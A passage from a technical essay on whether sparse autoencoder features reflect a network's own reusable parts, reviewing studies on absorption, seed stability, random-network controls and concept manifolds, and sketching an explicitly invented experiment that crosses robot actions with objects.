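On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. Its lead over raw activations is tiny in both models. As the researchers point out, these tests withheld no combinations, so they show that DL-FISTA is practical with 16,384 features but not that it recombines concepts in a real network. The evidence of failure on held-out combinations comes from artificial data with random directions, and trained networks may arrange their concepts differently.

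### A class of photographs left out of training

Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on the vectors that the image model DINOv3 produces for photographs from Imagenette, a dataset with ten classes such as chain saws and tench (a fish). To detect a class, they chose up to 20 features and counted a photograph as a member if all the chosen features fired.

A linear classifier on the original vectors reached an F1 of about 0.998, while the best combinations of features reached 0.897 for TopK SAEs and 0.752 for ReLU SAEs. The information is therefore easy to read from the vectors but harder from these features. The researchers caution that the classifier had more supervision. It used the class labels to fit all its weights, whereas the SAEs trained without labels, and the researchers used the labels only to choose among the finished features. The classifier was also scored on the same photographs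 it was fitted to.

They also left all the tench out of SAE training. With tench included, a single TopK feature detected them with an F1 of 0.98. Without them, the best combination of features reached 0.80. The F1 for ReLU SAEs fell from 0.87 to 0.74, with a precision of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.61, which means they missed 39% of the tench.

This result is more encouraging than the artificial experiments, since features learned from other classes were useful for a new one. But the test was favourable, because tench are the easiest class to separate in the original vectors and the researchers used labelled photographs of tench to choose the features. It also tested a new kind of object rather than a new combination of familiar parts.

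### Changing how the dictionary is trained

Some simple remedies don't work. Chanin and colleagues found that adjusting an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to remove absorption. Anders and colleagues penalized similar feature directions, but in their toy model this didn't help the SAEs find the parts.

Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka SAEs, are a more promising way to reduce absorption. They train the first few features to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and do the same for larger sets that each include the previous one, up to the full dictionary. Suppose the first set contains "starts with S" but not "short". If the general feature doesn't fire on "short", the first set reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is 2. If it fires, the error is 1. Absorption lowers the L1 penalty by only $0.59\lambda$, so it now reduces the total loss only if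 $\lambda$ is above about 1.7.

However, the first set is itself a dictionary with too few features, which is the condition under which hedging occurs. Nesting also can't separate parts that always occur together. In Bolik and colleagues' test with adjectives, training against absorption made little difference to the lost features.

Another option is to decide in advance what the features should represent. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) does this for the vectors that the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 computes from its prompts. It gives each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", its own block of ten numbers. Training fits the values in these blocks and a decoder that turns the blocks into the prompt's vector. A block is zero when the prompt lacks the concept and otherwise has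 the same values in every prompt, so "blond hair" must have the same representation whether the person is on a horse or a boat.

The researchers trained this dictionary on about 1,500 prompts, leaving out some combinations. In some settings, for example, the prompts included blue-eyed characters with brown hair but none with blond hair. They then swapped the block for brown hair with the block for blond hair and generated images from the result. They judged the images by eye, and the hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 they inspected. They note that hair colour may be an easy case and that the swaps sometimes changed other parts of the image.

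This is direct evidence that a dictionary can support new combinations when its training ties each part to one representation. Such training would suit LIBERO, where the simulator records the objects and goals. But the dictionary can only contain factors that someone has listed, so it can't reveal how the policy divides up its tasks.

DL-FISTA needs no labels, and it can learn faster when it starts from an SAE's dictionary. With 100 concepts, it reached a score of 0.94 on held-out combinations within five rounds of updates when it started from a TopK SAE's dictionary, compared with about 50 rounds from a random start. With 5,000 concepts or more, neither start led to a good dictionary. Robot dictionaries have between about 2,000 and 16,000 features, so if policies store that many concepts, current methods may not find them.

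### An object that never moves

All these methods depend on the data separating the factors. Suppose again that the soup always stands on the left, and that the policy represents "soup" and "left" as two directions, $u_s$ and $u_l$, that are always active together at equal strength. For any vector $w$,

$$u_s+u_l=(u_s+w)+(u_l-w)$$

Every choice of $w$ gives a pair of features that reconstructs the data equally well, and so does a single feature for the sum. The original pair therefore can't be identified from the recordings, and the sparsity penalty is lower for the single feature, so an unsupervised dictionary doesn't have to separate the soup from its place. Labels don't help, because "soup" and "left" apply to exactly the same frames. A supervised dictionary with a block for each label could still divide the sum between the blocks in any way.

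LIBERO-Goal is close to this situation because it keeps the objects and their layout fixed. Swann and colleagues built their OpenVLA dictionary from this suite, as Ahmed and colleagues did with one of theirs. A feature from either dictionary that seems to track an object could just as well track the object's location. The same ambiguity arises when researchers ask whether π0.5's movements follow an object or fixed coordinates.

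In LIBERO-Spatial, the bowl's location varies, but the bowl is always there. The SAE can represent something constant through its fixed offset, $b_{\text{dec}}$, so "bowl in view" might not get a feature.

Researchers could record the policy's activations in scenes where the soup has moved and train the SAE on those too. They wouldn't need to retrain the policy, and it wouldn't have to succeed in the new scenes. If the policy stores the soup and its place separately, the two directions would then vary independently.

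Even so, the dictionary might keep the combinations. If the soup is on the left half the time and on the right the other half, features for "soup on the left" and "soup on the right" still incur a sparsity penalty of only 1.41 per frame, compared with 2 for separate object and place features. Training is more likely to produce features for the parts when they also occur alone, or when the data contain far more combinations than the dictionary has features. A dictionary of 2,048 features can easily store a separate feature for each of the ten combinations of five objects and two places.

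## What a dictionary leaves undecided about the network's own code

Better data and training can bring a dictionary closer to the parts of a task, but the dictionary is still a description of recorded activations. A common argument for drawing conclusions about the network itself goes like this:

1. The features rebuild the network's activations accurately.
2. People can name the features.
3. Steering with a feature changes behaviour in the way its name suggests.
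4. The network therefore computes with the parts that the features represent.

The earlier example with four actions and five objects shows the gap in this argument. Suppose the network adds an action vector to an object vector. The dictionary of 9 part features and the dictionary of 20 combination features can both rebuild every activation exactly. People can name the features in both, and features from either can make the robot grasp the soup. The three premises hold for both dictionaries, so we can't use them to determine which one matches the network's own code.

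### Accurate reconstruction from the wrong features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an SAE needs the right features to rebuild activations well. The test used artificial activations with 100 coordinates, each the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200 random ones. Each SAE had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

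When all the directions were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match. A TopK SAE found 99.9 percent of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK found 43 percent of the directions, while the other three found 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

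Wrong features can reconstruct activations well because the dictionary has many more features than the space has dimensions. For any vector in 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about a third with it, which accounts for a ninth of its squared length. Adding more directions to fit what remains soon captures most of the vector.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared a normal SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B with three versions that kept some weights at or near random values. With JumpReLU and 160 features active, the normal SAE explained 85 percent of the variance. An SAE with fixed random directions explained 58 percent, and one with fixed random encoder weights explained 60 percent. The third version could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It explained 79 percent.

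Much of the paper's case depends on this third version, which is less random than it sounds. A direction can stay within the limit and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to its starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02. The versions with fixed weights are a fairer test. In those, learning the directions improves reconstruction considerably, but random directions can still explain more than half the variance.

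### Missing features and divisible features

An SAE that finds real directions may still not find the network's basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. To test completeness they developed SAE stitching, which moves features between SAEs of different sizes trained on the same activations. They applied it to eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. It works as follows:

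1. For each feature in the larger SAE, they find the highest cosine between its direction and any direction in the smaller SAE.
2. If the cosine is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2), they class the feature as novel and add it to the smaller SAE. This usually reduces the reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE was missing something.
3. If the cosine is above the threshold, adding the feature would count the same information twice. They therefore swap it, along with any related features, for its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

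Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smallest SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than usual, and the second-smallest's was 0.29 higher.

Some features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those features. Leask and colleagues therefore trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's feature directions. The meta-SAE described 49,152 GPT-2 features using 2,304 meta-features, with about four for each feature. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a feature's meta-features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five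 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

The breakdown is far from complete, since the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions. One of the meta-features it used to break down the feature for the Android operating system represented Californian cities. A meta-SAE is an SAE, so its units may not be atomic either. If it divided a "grasp soup" feature into grasping and soup, we would learn that the feature's direction is close to the sum of those two directions. The policy could still use the combination as a unit, as the maze solvers may do with pairs of cells.

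Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. This is reasonable advice for finding a useful feature, but it doesn't help much with counting how many of an agent's features are reusable, because the count can change with dictionary size.

### Different seeds and different data

SAEs of the same size can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the output of one feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and the SAEs differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both produced it, with a cosine similarity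 of at least 0.7 in each case.

Two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. Among nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. Many of the unshared features had convincing descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10.

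Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that suitable training can make SAEs much more consistent. For TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, matched features had an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 across seeds, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because many features can lack a close match even when the average is 0.80. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half as large as those behind the other result, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

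They also cite a theorem that guarantees the same dictionary every time, apart from the order and scale of its features. The theorem requires perfect reconstruction with at most $k$ active features, and no two such codes may produce the same activation. For a dictionary of $m$ features, the data must also include a suitable set of

$$n=k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

vectors. Swann and colleagues' dictionaries for the π0.5 backbone have $m=2{,}048$ and $k=100$, which gives about $10^{346}$ vectors. They had 273,465 frames from LIBERO. The theorem's requirement is sufficient but not necessary: in one artificial test, the formula asks for 940,800 vectors, and the SAEs of Song and colleagues recovered the true directions well from 50,000. It therefore tells us little about whether a real dictionary is unique.

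Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a better reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Removing the unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or next-word prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. Unstable features also responded more often to word fragments. Seed dependence may therefore affect mostly unimportant features.

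The unstable features also spanned much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs often divide the same region of the activation space in different ways. But by their measure, this subspace has about 60 percent as many dimensions as the whole space, so the similarity between runs is weaker evidence than it would be for a smaller subspace.

A feature can also be consistent across seeds without being correct. If merging "grasp" and "soup" lowers the training loss, every seed may learn the same merged feature. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, the SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable, with less than 1 percent of their features unstable. The same penalty led to merged features in the toy model of Anders and colleagues.

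All these comparisons kept the training data fixed. SAEs trained on different collections of text share even fewer features, at least in GPT-2. One reason may be that SAEs give common concepts more than their share of features. In artificial data with too many concepts for the dictionary, Song and colleagues found that the number of features for a group of concepts grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power of 1.4. At that rate, if soup appeared twice as often as bowls, it would get about 2.6 times as many features. Dictionaries trained on LIBERO and DROID could therefore divide the same policy's activity differently.

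Features that recur in different networks would be harder to attribute to one SAE's random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues cite research that matched features between language-model architectures. But networks given the same text could share features because of that text.

### Names for features of untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much an SAE can find in a network that has learned nothing. They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to versions with random weights, some of which kept the trained vector for each token while others randomised those too. They trained TopK SAEs on all of these models. A language model described a sample of the features, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones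 on which the feature fired.

The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. A random network without this change still gives the word "soup" a consistent vector, so an SAE can find a feature for the word even though the network has learned nothing about soup.

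The trained networks did differ in how many kinds of token activated each feature. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy

$$H=-\sum_v \pi(v)\ln\pi(v)$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks but not in the random ones, where features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. High entropy isn't enough by itself, because features in the control with changing token vectors had it too. It is more convincing when the feature also has an accurate description.

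Other measures vary in how well they pass this test:

| Measure | Tells trained from random? | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | Not reliably | Pythia |
| Score for automatic descriptions | Not reliably | Pythia, GPT-2 |
| Variety of tokens that activate a feature | Yes, mainly in later layers | Pythia |
| Reappearance across seeds | Yes | GPT-2 |
| Names that still apply in new episodes | Yes | OpenVLA |

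For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that most stable features disappeared when they trained the SAEs on a random network. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues ran the control on an untrained copy of the policy, and none of the names still applied. Their names had to match events in the simulator, such as the gripper closing, which is harder for a random network to imitate than responding to a word. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. The problem may therefore be less severe for agents than for language models, but each new dictionary still needs the control.

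### Editing facts with random directions

Steering should be better evidence than feature names, because it tests what the network does with a direction. But Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with random parts could also support edits. They used RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether an edit can change one fact without changing others. For example, an edit should make Gemma place Paris in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French. The method encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and learns which feature values to transfer from Tokyo to Paris.

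With at least 160 features active, normal BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. SAEs with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, and one with fixed random encoder weights scored 0.63. The method can transfer many features at once, so random directions could add up to the right change even if none of them represents a country. A successful edit with a large, fitted set of features is therefore weak evidence of what any one of them represents.

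The learned directions still did better, and Ma and colleagues' rotation control also suggests that SAE features are not an arbitrary division of the activation. Steering with one feature, chosen in advance and compared with random directions, makes this kind of success less likely. Researchers would still have to check what happens to the other parts before concluding that the network uses the direction as a separate part.

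### Parts that need several directions

So far we have assumed that each part of the network's code is one direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B represents days of the week, temperatures and colours along curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses positions along the curve. They describe an activation as a sum of points on several shapes:

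$$x=\sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present, $m_i$ is the value of concept $i$, and $f_i$ maps that value to a point in activation space. If every shape is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the usual picture of one direction per concept.

Suppose a robot policy stores the gripper's angle $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ on a circle, in a plane used for nothing else. Four features, one for each direction along each axis, can rebuild every angle exactly. Twelve features spaced 30 degrees apart can also do this, by combining the two nearest to the angle. The average L1 penalty is 1.27 with four features and 1.02 with twelve, so training favours the twelve if the dictionary has room for them.

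None of those twelve features represents the gripper's angle as a whole. If each task uses only a few angles, each feature fires in only a few tasks, and Swann and colleagues' classifier would tend to label it memorised, even though the policy uses the same circle in every task. A factored code can therefore look like a collection of task-specific features.

Bhalla and colleagues call this arrangement tiling and contrast it with capture, in which the same small group of features rebuilds every point on the shape. In practice, SAEs often produce a mixture of the two, with redundant features that cover overlapping parts of the shape. In artificial data with four shapes present at once, SAEs captured the shapes best when about four features were active at a time.

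Tiling could also explain some of the disagreement between seeds, because turning all twelve features by 15 degrees would give an equally good dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a similar idea with 100 artificial directions, 20 of which shared a plane. Features for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while features for the other 80 reappeared in almost every run. They caution that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real network has the same cause.

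Single-feature steering can fail for the same reason. Strengthening the feature at 30 degrees moves the activation off the circle instead of turning it towards 60 degrees. If the robot then behaves oddly, we can't conclude that it doesn't use the gripper's angle.

Researchers can try to group such features after training. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the groups in artificial data by modeling which features fire together more or less often than expected. Both kinds of relationship matter because features for distant angles almost never fire together, so a search for strongly correlated features, such as the one Deng and colleagues used to build modules, could fail to group them. Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping the best available method but an unreliable one, because some features respond to parts of several shapes.

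### What the reconstruction leaves out

The features also omit whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. A larger dictionary could represent some of this missing information. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, although the number of features active at a time rose only from 35 to 44. The error was still falling at the largest size, so even that dictionary was probably incomplete.

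An SAE can split a curved part between its features and its error. Suppose it keeps only the nearest of the twelve gripper features. If the gripper is 10 degrees to either side of that feature's direction, the activation is $\cos 10°$, or 0.98, in both cases, so only the error shows which side the gripper is on. The error in this example averages only about 2 percent of the vector's squared length, but a later layer could use it to aim the gripper.

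The remainder's small size is therefore no reason to ignore it, as OpenVLA's failures with Jin and colleagues' near-perfect reconstructions also suggest. The policy may have a clear feature for soup even if the dictionary doesn't.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAE features were the network's own parts, we might expect them to find concepts better than simpler methods do. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 that found SAEs performed poorly in practical applications or generalised poorly across tasks. They also tested how well a classifier could identify concepts, such as a text's language or topic, from the single best feature. With 225 features active, a normal BatchTopK SAE and one with fixed random directions both reached an accuracy of 0.70, where chance was 0.50. Some of the 73,728 features will match a concept by luck.

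Linear probes on the original activations are a harder baseline to beat, and they did at least as well as SAE features in experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Jin and colleagues also found that a principal-component direction changed π0.5's behaviour about as effectively as their SAE feature. SAEs have therefore not shown a clear advantage when researchers already know what they are looking for.

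These comparisons provide better evidence about usefulness than about the network's code. A probe can detect "grasp" even if the network has no separate part for it, as with the combination code. An SAE could also lose to a probe because its features are narrow, even if the network combines its parts well. Unlike a probe, an SAE can suggest factors that nobody thought to label. For the objects and goals that LIBERO already records, starting with a probe takes less work.

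### Which inferences survive

A feature that recurs across seeds, and doesn't appear when the same SAE is trained on a random network, is good evidence that training gave the network some structure along that direction. If the individual features change but their subspace recurs, the same conclusion applies to the subspace. Neither result shows whether the structure is a basic part or a combination of such parts.

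If steering with the feature changes behaviour and steering with comparable random directions doesn't, the network can respond to the feature's direction in the tasks tested, but it may not in others.

It is harder to infer anything from a missing or narrow feature. The policy may have no separate part for soup, or the SAE may have merged that part with an action, split it across many narrow features or left it in the reconstruction error. The high share of memorised features that Swann and colleagues reported depends on their dictionaries and classifier, so it doesn't establish that the policies memorised the same share of what they learned. Even a dictionary full of clean, general features wouldn't establish that a policy generalises, because later layers might respond only to particular combinations of those features.

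## A test of whether features are reused across tasks

Researchers could distinguish most of these possibilities in one experiment by controlling which actions and objects occur together. Suppose a team fine-tunes a robot policy for this purpose. The team and all its numbers are invented, but most of its methods come from published studies.

### Crossing actions with objects

The robot learns the four actions and five objects of the earlier example. The team uses 15 of the 20 combinations for training. It keeps the other five out of the policy's fine-tuning, the SAE's training data and the episodes used to name features:

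| | Soup | Bowl | Cup | Plate | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | held out | train | train | train | train |
| Push | train | held out | train | train | train |
| Lift | train | train | held out | train | held out |
| Place | train | train | train | held out | train |

Every object still appears with three actions, and every action with at least three objects, so only the pairing in a held-out combination is new.

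In every episode, the team puts all five objects on the table and assigns their five places at random. The background and lighting don't depend on the task. These controls help separate features for objects from features for places or scenes.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, define this kind of test for world models, which are networks that predict how an environment changes after an action. Let $\mathcal Z_k$ be the set of values that factor $k$ takes in training, $\mathcal A$ the set of actions and $\mathcal C^{\text{train}}$ the set of combinations that occur together. The test combinations must satisfy

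$$\mathcal C^{\text{test}}\subseteq \mathcal Z_1\times\cdots\times\mathcal Z_K\times\mathcal A,\qquad \mathcal C^{\text{test}}\not\subseteq\mathcal C^{\text{train}}$$

The first condition requires each factor's test values to be familiar from training, and the second requires some combinations of those values to be new. Nam and colleagues check the first condition on the data, for example by requiring at least 95 percent of each factor's test values to lie where training values were reasonably common. The team should check the arm's positions and speeds in the same way, because pushing a bowl might take the arm somewhere it never went in training.

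### Whether the robot can perform the new combinations

When the team simply asks for each task, the robot succeeds in 92 percent of episodes for the trained combinations and 84 percent for the held-out ones.

The team needs this check because in its main test it will change features to try to make the robot perform a held-out combination. If the robot could hardly ever push the bowl when asked directly, the team would learn little from a failed intervention about how the robot represents bowls. The team could still test interventions that lead to trained combinations, but those wouldn't show that the parts work in new pairings.

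Nam and colleagues' results suggest that many networks would fail the check. They trained world models on Push-T, in which an agent pushes a block to a target, and tested them on Avoid-T, in which the agent must move around the block. In the training data, an agent far from the block usually moves towards it, so a model can predict well while largely ignoring the action it receives. Predictions and planning became worse on the new tasks, even for models that received the true positions instead of images, so poor vision wasn't the only cause.

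Poor training also makes analysis of an agent's internals unreliable. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) report in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that their initial results were inconsistent because they hadn't trained their agents effectively.

Success on the held-out combinations is also limited evidence. A policy such as π0.5 learns from a large amount of robot data before fine-tuning, and it may have learned pushing bowls as a complete routine during that earlier training. Training a policy from scratch on the 15 combinations would rule this out, if the policy became competent enough to test.

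### Fitting and naming the features

The team records 200 episodes of each trained combination, 3,000 in all. It uses 2,000 to fit the SAEs and 1,000 to name the features. It fits one SAE per layer to all 15 tasks together and encodes every token separately.

The test repeats the fit with five random seeds and keeps only features that recur in at least four. Ahmed and colleagues found that OpenVLA dictionaries from two seeds shared 81 to 83 percent of their named features, and that 73 percent of the shared features had the same name in both. Only about 60 percent of named features therefore kept both their direction and their name.

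The team names features using a rule like MIND's, with the concepts and thresholds fixed in advance. All the objects are always in view, so "bowl" here means that the instruction is about the bowl. The team also requires a feature to fire on at least half the relevant frames in every trained combination that contains its object or action.

Two invented features show why this matters. Feature A fires on about 85 percent of the frames in each of the three trained bowl tasks. Feature B fires on 90 percent of the frames when the robot grasps the bowl, and never fires in any other task. Both have perfect precision for "bowl", and their recall over the three tasks is 0.85 and 0.30. Both therefore pass MIND's minimum recall of 0.05, but only feature A passes the stricter rule. When the robot pushes the bowl, feature A fires on 78 percent of frames and feature B on none.

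The team has to calculate precision over all five held-out combinations together. In the episodes where the robot pushes the bowl, "bowl" is always true, so even a feature that fired constantly would have perfect precision. Each object appears in one of the five combinations, so the same feature would have a precision of 20 percent across all of them.

In the team's main dictionary, 40 features qualify for an object name, and 29 of those names still apply in the held-out combinations. The other 11 features are shared among the trained tasks but don't transfer.

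### Decoding an object across actions

The dictionary may have missed or merged some of the policy's parts, so the team also tests the activations directly. It trains a linear decoder to tell the soup from the bowl when the robot lifts or places them, then tests the decoder when the robot grasps or pushes them. Both objects occur with all four actions, so recognising the action doesn't help the decoder identify the object. Training a decoder under some conditions and testing it under others is called a test of cross-condition generalisation.

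If activations are sums, $z_{a,o}=\mu+u_a+w_o$, the difference between the averages for soup and bowl is the same for every action:

$$d=\tfrac12\big[(z_{\text{lift,soup}}-z_{\text{lift,bowl}})+(z_{\text{place,soup}}-z_{\text{place,bowl}})\big]=w_{\text{soup}}-w_{\text{bowl}}$$

A decoder that uses the direction $d$ can therefore also separate the objects when the robot pushes them. If each of the 20 combinations instead had its own perpendicular direction, $d$ would have a dot product of zero with both "push soup" and "push bowl". The decoder would then perform at chance on pushing, even though it would still be perfect on lifting and placing.

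The action vector could shift both objects' scores by the same amount, in which case the decoder might label every episode soup even though soup episodes always score higher than bowl episodes. To avoid counting this as a failure, the team measures how often the decoder ranks a soup episode above a bowl episode. They repeat this for all ten pairs of objects, each time training on the actions that have training data for both objects. The average is 99 percent for the training actions and 91 percent for the other actions, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

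The team records these activations at the positions where the policy computes its movement. A decoder would succeed with almost any network at the position of the word "soup", because the input there is the same word in every task.

The method comes from neuroscience, in particular from work such as *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and pre-frontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2019). More recently, *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) recorded neurons while people played a joystick game with prey and predators. Neurons responded to mixtures of the player's position, the other agents' positions and gaze direction, yet the study links the geometry of the population's activity to generalisation across position and gaze. Similarly, a policy's code for objects could generalise even if many SAE features responded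 to mixtures of variables.

A poor score wouldn't prove that the code is joint, because later layers can use information that a linear decoder can't. Wang and colleagues trained agents to reach one goal in a maze, froze the layers that represented the maze, and trained new agents on top of them to reach other goals. The frozen layers helped the new agents learn faster only when the part that estimated future reward was non-linear. Their method tests whether a new agent can reuse a representation, not whether the original agent does.

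### Steering in held-out combinations

The team then asks the robot to grasp the bowl. While the robot acts, the team ablates the features for grasping and sets those for pushing to their typical values in the trained push tasks. The robot pushes the bowl in 48 percent of episodes, compared with 3 percent when the team adds random directions of equal length.

Ahmed and colleagues similarly clamped OpenVLA features in the held-out tenth task of each suite. For the twelve movement concepts that worked, the features did about as well as directions fitted to labels, which moved the arm the intended way in 95 to 100 percent of steps. The effects therefore transfer to a similar task, but the test included no new pairing of an action with an object.

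In π0.5, they clamped a feature named for movement in the positive $x$ direction, and such movement fell from 36 to 6 percent of steps. When they clamped random features, the figure was 48 percent. The named feature reliably predicted the movement, but clamping it pushed the arm the opposite way. So even when a feature's name identifies the right variable, we may not be able to predict from the name what strengthening the feature will do.

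### Swapping the object

Steering requires the team to choose each feature's value. An interchange intervention instead takes the values from the network's response to another input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) credits the method to Geiger and colleagues, in papers from 2020 and 2021. The network processes a base input, but the researchers fix part of its internal state to the value it would have for a source input. In the notation of *PLOT* (2026), if $s(x)$ is the state of that part for input $x$, the output is

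$$\mathcal N\big(x^{\text{base}};\ \mathrm{do}(s\leftarrow s(x^{\text{source}}))\big)$$

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) gives a simple example with a network that repeats sequences. The base input, "X d Y c", matches the target, "b d a c", only in the second and fourth positions, and the source input, "b 4 a 1", matches it only in the first and third. If inserting what the network stored for the source's first and third symbols into its run on the base makes it output "b d a c", the network has combined parts of two inputs into a sequence that neither contained.

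The robot version works the same way. In the base episode, the team asks the robot to push the soup, and in the source episode to grasp the bowl. If $O$ is the set of features named for objects, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the two activations, the swap is

$$h'=h_b+\sum_{i\in O}\big(a_i(h_s)-a_i(h_b)\big)\,u_i$$

The team leaves the action features and everything the SAE failed to reconstruct unchanged. At every step, it makes the swap separately at each token position, matching the episodes by phase, such as approaching or touching the object. Treating positions separately can matter. When Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler and added a different vector at each position, SmolVLA completed the chosen task in 26 of 50 episodes. It never did so when they added a single averaged direction instead.

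After the swap, a policy that computes with separate parts should push the bowl. If the dictionary and the policy both had one unit per combination, the swap would turn off "push soup" and turn on "grasp bowl", so the robot would grasp the bowl. In that case, no feature would pass the stricter naming rule, and the team would have to include narrow features to run the swap. The two tasks have to differ in both action and object, because if the source task were "push bowl", the robot would push the bowl whether the policy used separate parts or one unit per combination.

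The bowl also has to be in a different place in the source episode, so that the arm's path shows whether the features represent the bowl or its location.

There are 54 pairs of trained tasks that lead to a held-out combination. The team runs ten episodes for each and records what the robot does:

| What the team swaps (invented results) | Old action, new object | Base task | Source task | Reaches for the source location | Other |
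|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE object features | 61% | 20% | 5% | 4% | 10% |
| Object subspace found by linear probes | 68% | 14% | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| Rotated features | 17% | 45% | 12% | 5% | 21% |
| Random directions | 2% | 79% | 0% | 1% | 18% |

The 61 percent figure is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network does what a simple model of the task predicts. This model has two variables, action and object, and the swap changes only the object. The robot's direct success rate of 84 percent is a rough ceiling on this accuracy. Random directions reach 2 percent, so the SAE features cover $(61-2)/(84-2)$, or 72 percent, of the range between random directions and the ceiling.

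The choice of task pairs affects this score. If the team drew both tasks at random from the 15, the two tasks would share an object a fifth of the time, and an intervention that did nothing would score up to 20 percent. The 540 episodes also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only five combinations. If SAE features were no better than random directions, they would still beat them in all five about once in 32 experiments. Repeating the study with different combinations held out would be more convincing than running more episodes.

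As with the country modules, a high additivity residual wouldn't count against a successful swap.

### Where in the network to swap

The instruction contains separate words for the action and the object. Swapping the features for "soup" and "bowl" at the object word in an early layer is almost the same as editing the instruction. Even a policy that encodes action and object jointly in its later layers would then push the bowl, if it can do so when asked. Near the output, an intervention can simply replay a movement, as with whole activations in π0.5's last layer. The most informative swap is therefore in the middle layers, at positions that have already combined information from both words, which is where the team obtained its results.

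The closest published experiment swapped features at the word itself. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares SAEs with block-sparse featurizers, in which each feature is a small group of directions, here three, that switch on together. The researchers trained both on about 52 million separate token activations from 45,344 DROID episodes. They then looked for the few features that could redirect a VLA called MolmoAct2 from one object to another:

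1. They put two objects at opposite ends of a table and ask the policy to pick up one of them.
2. They rank the features by how much their activation changes when the instruction names the other object.
3. They add features to the swap until it moves the predicted reach at least 75 percent as far as replacing the full activation does.
4. They remove any feature that the swap doesn't need to stay above that level.

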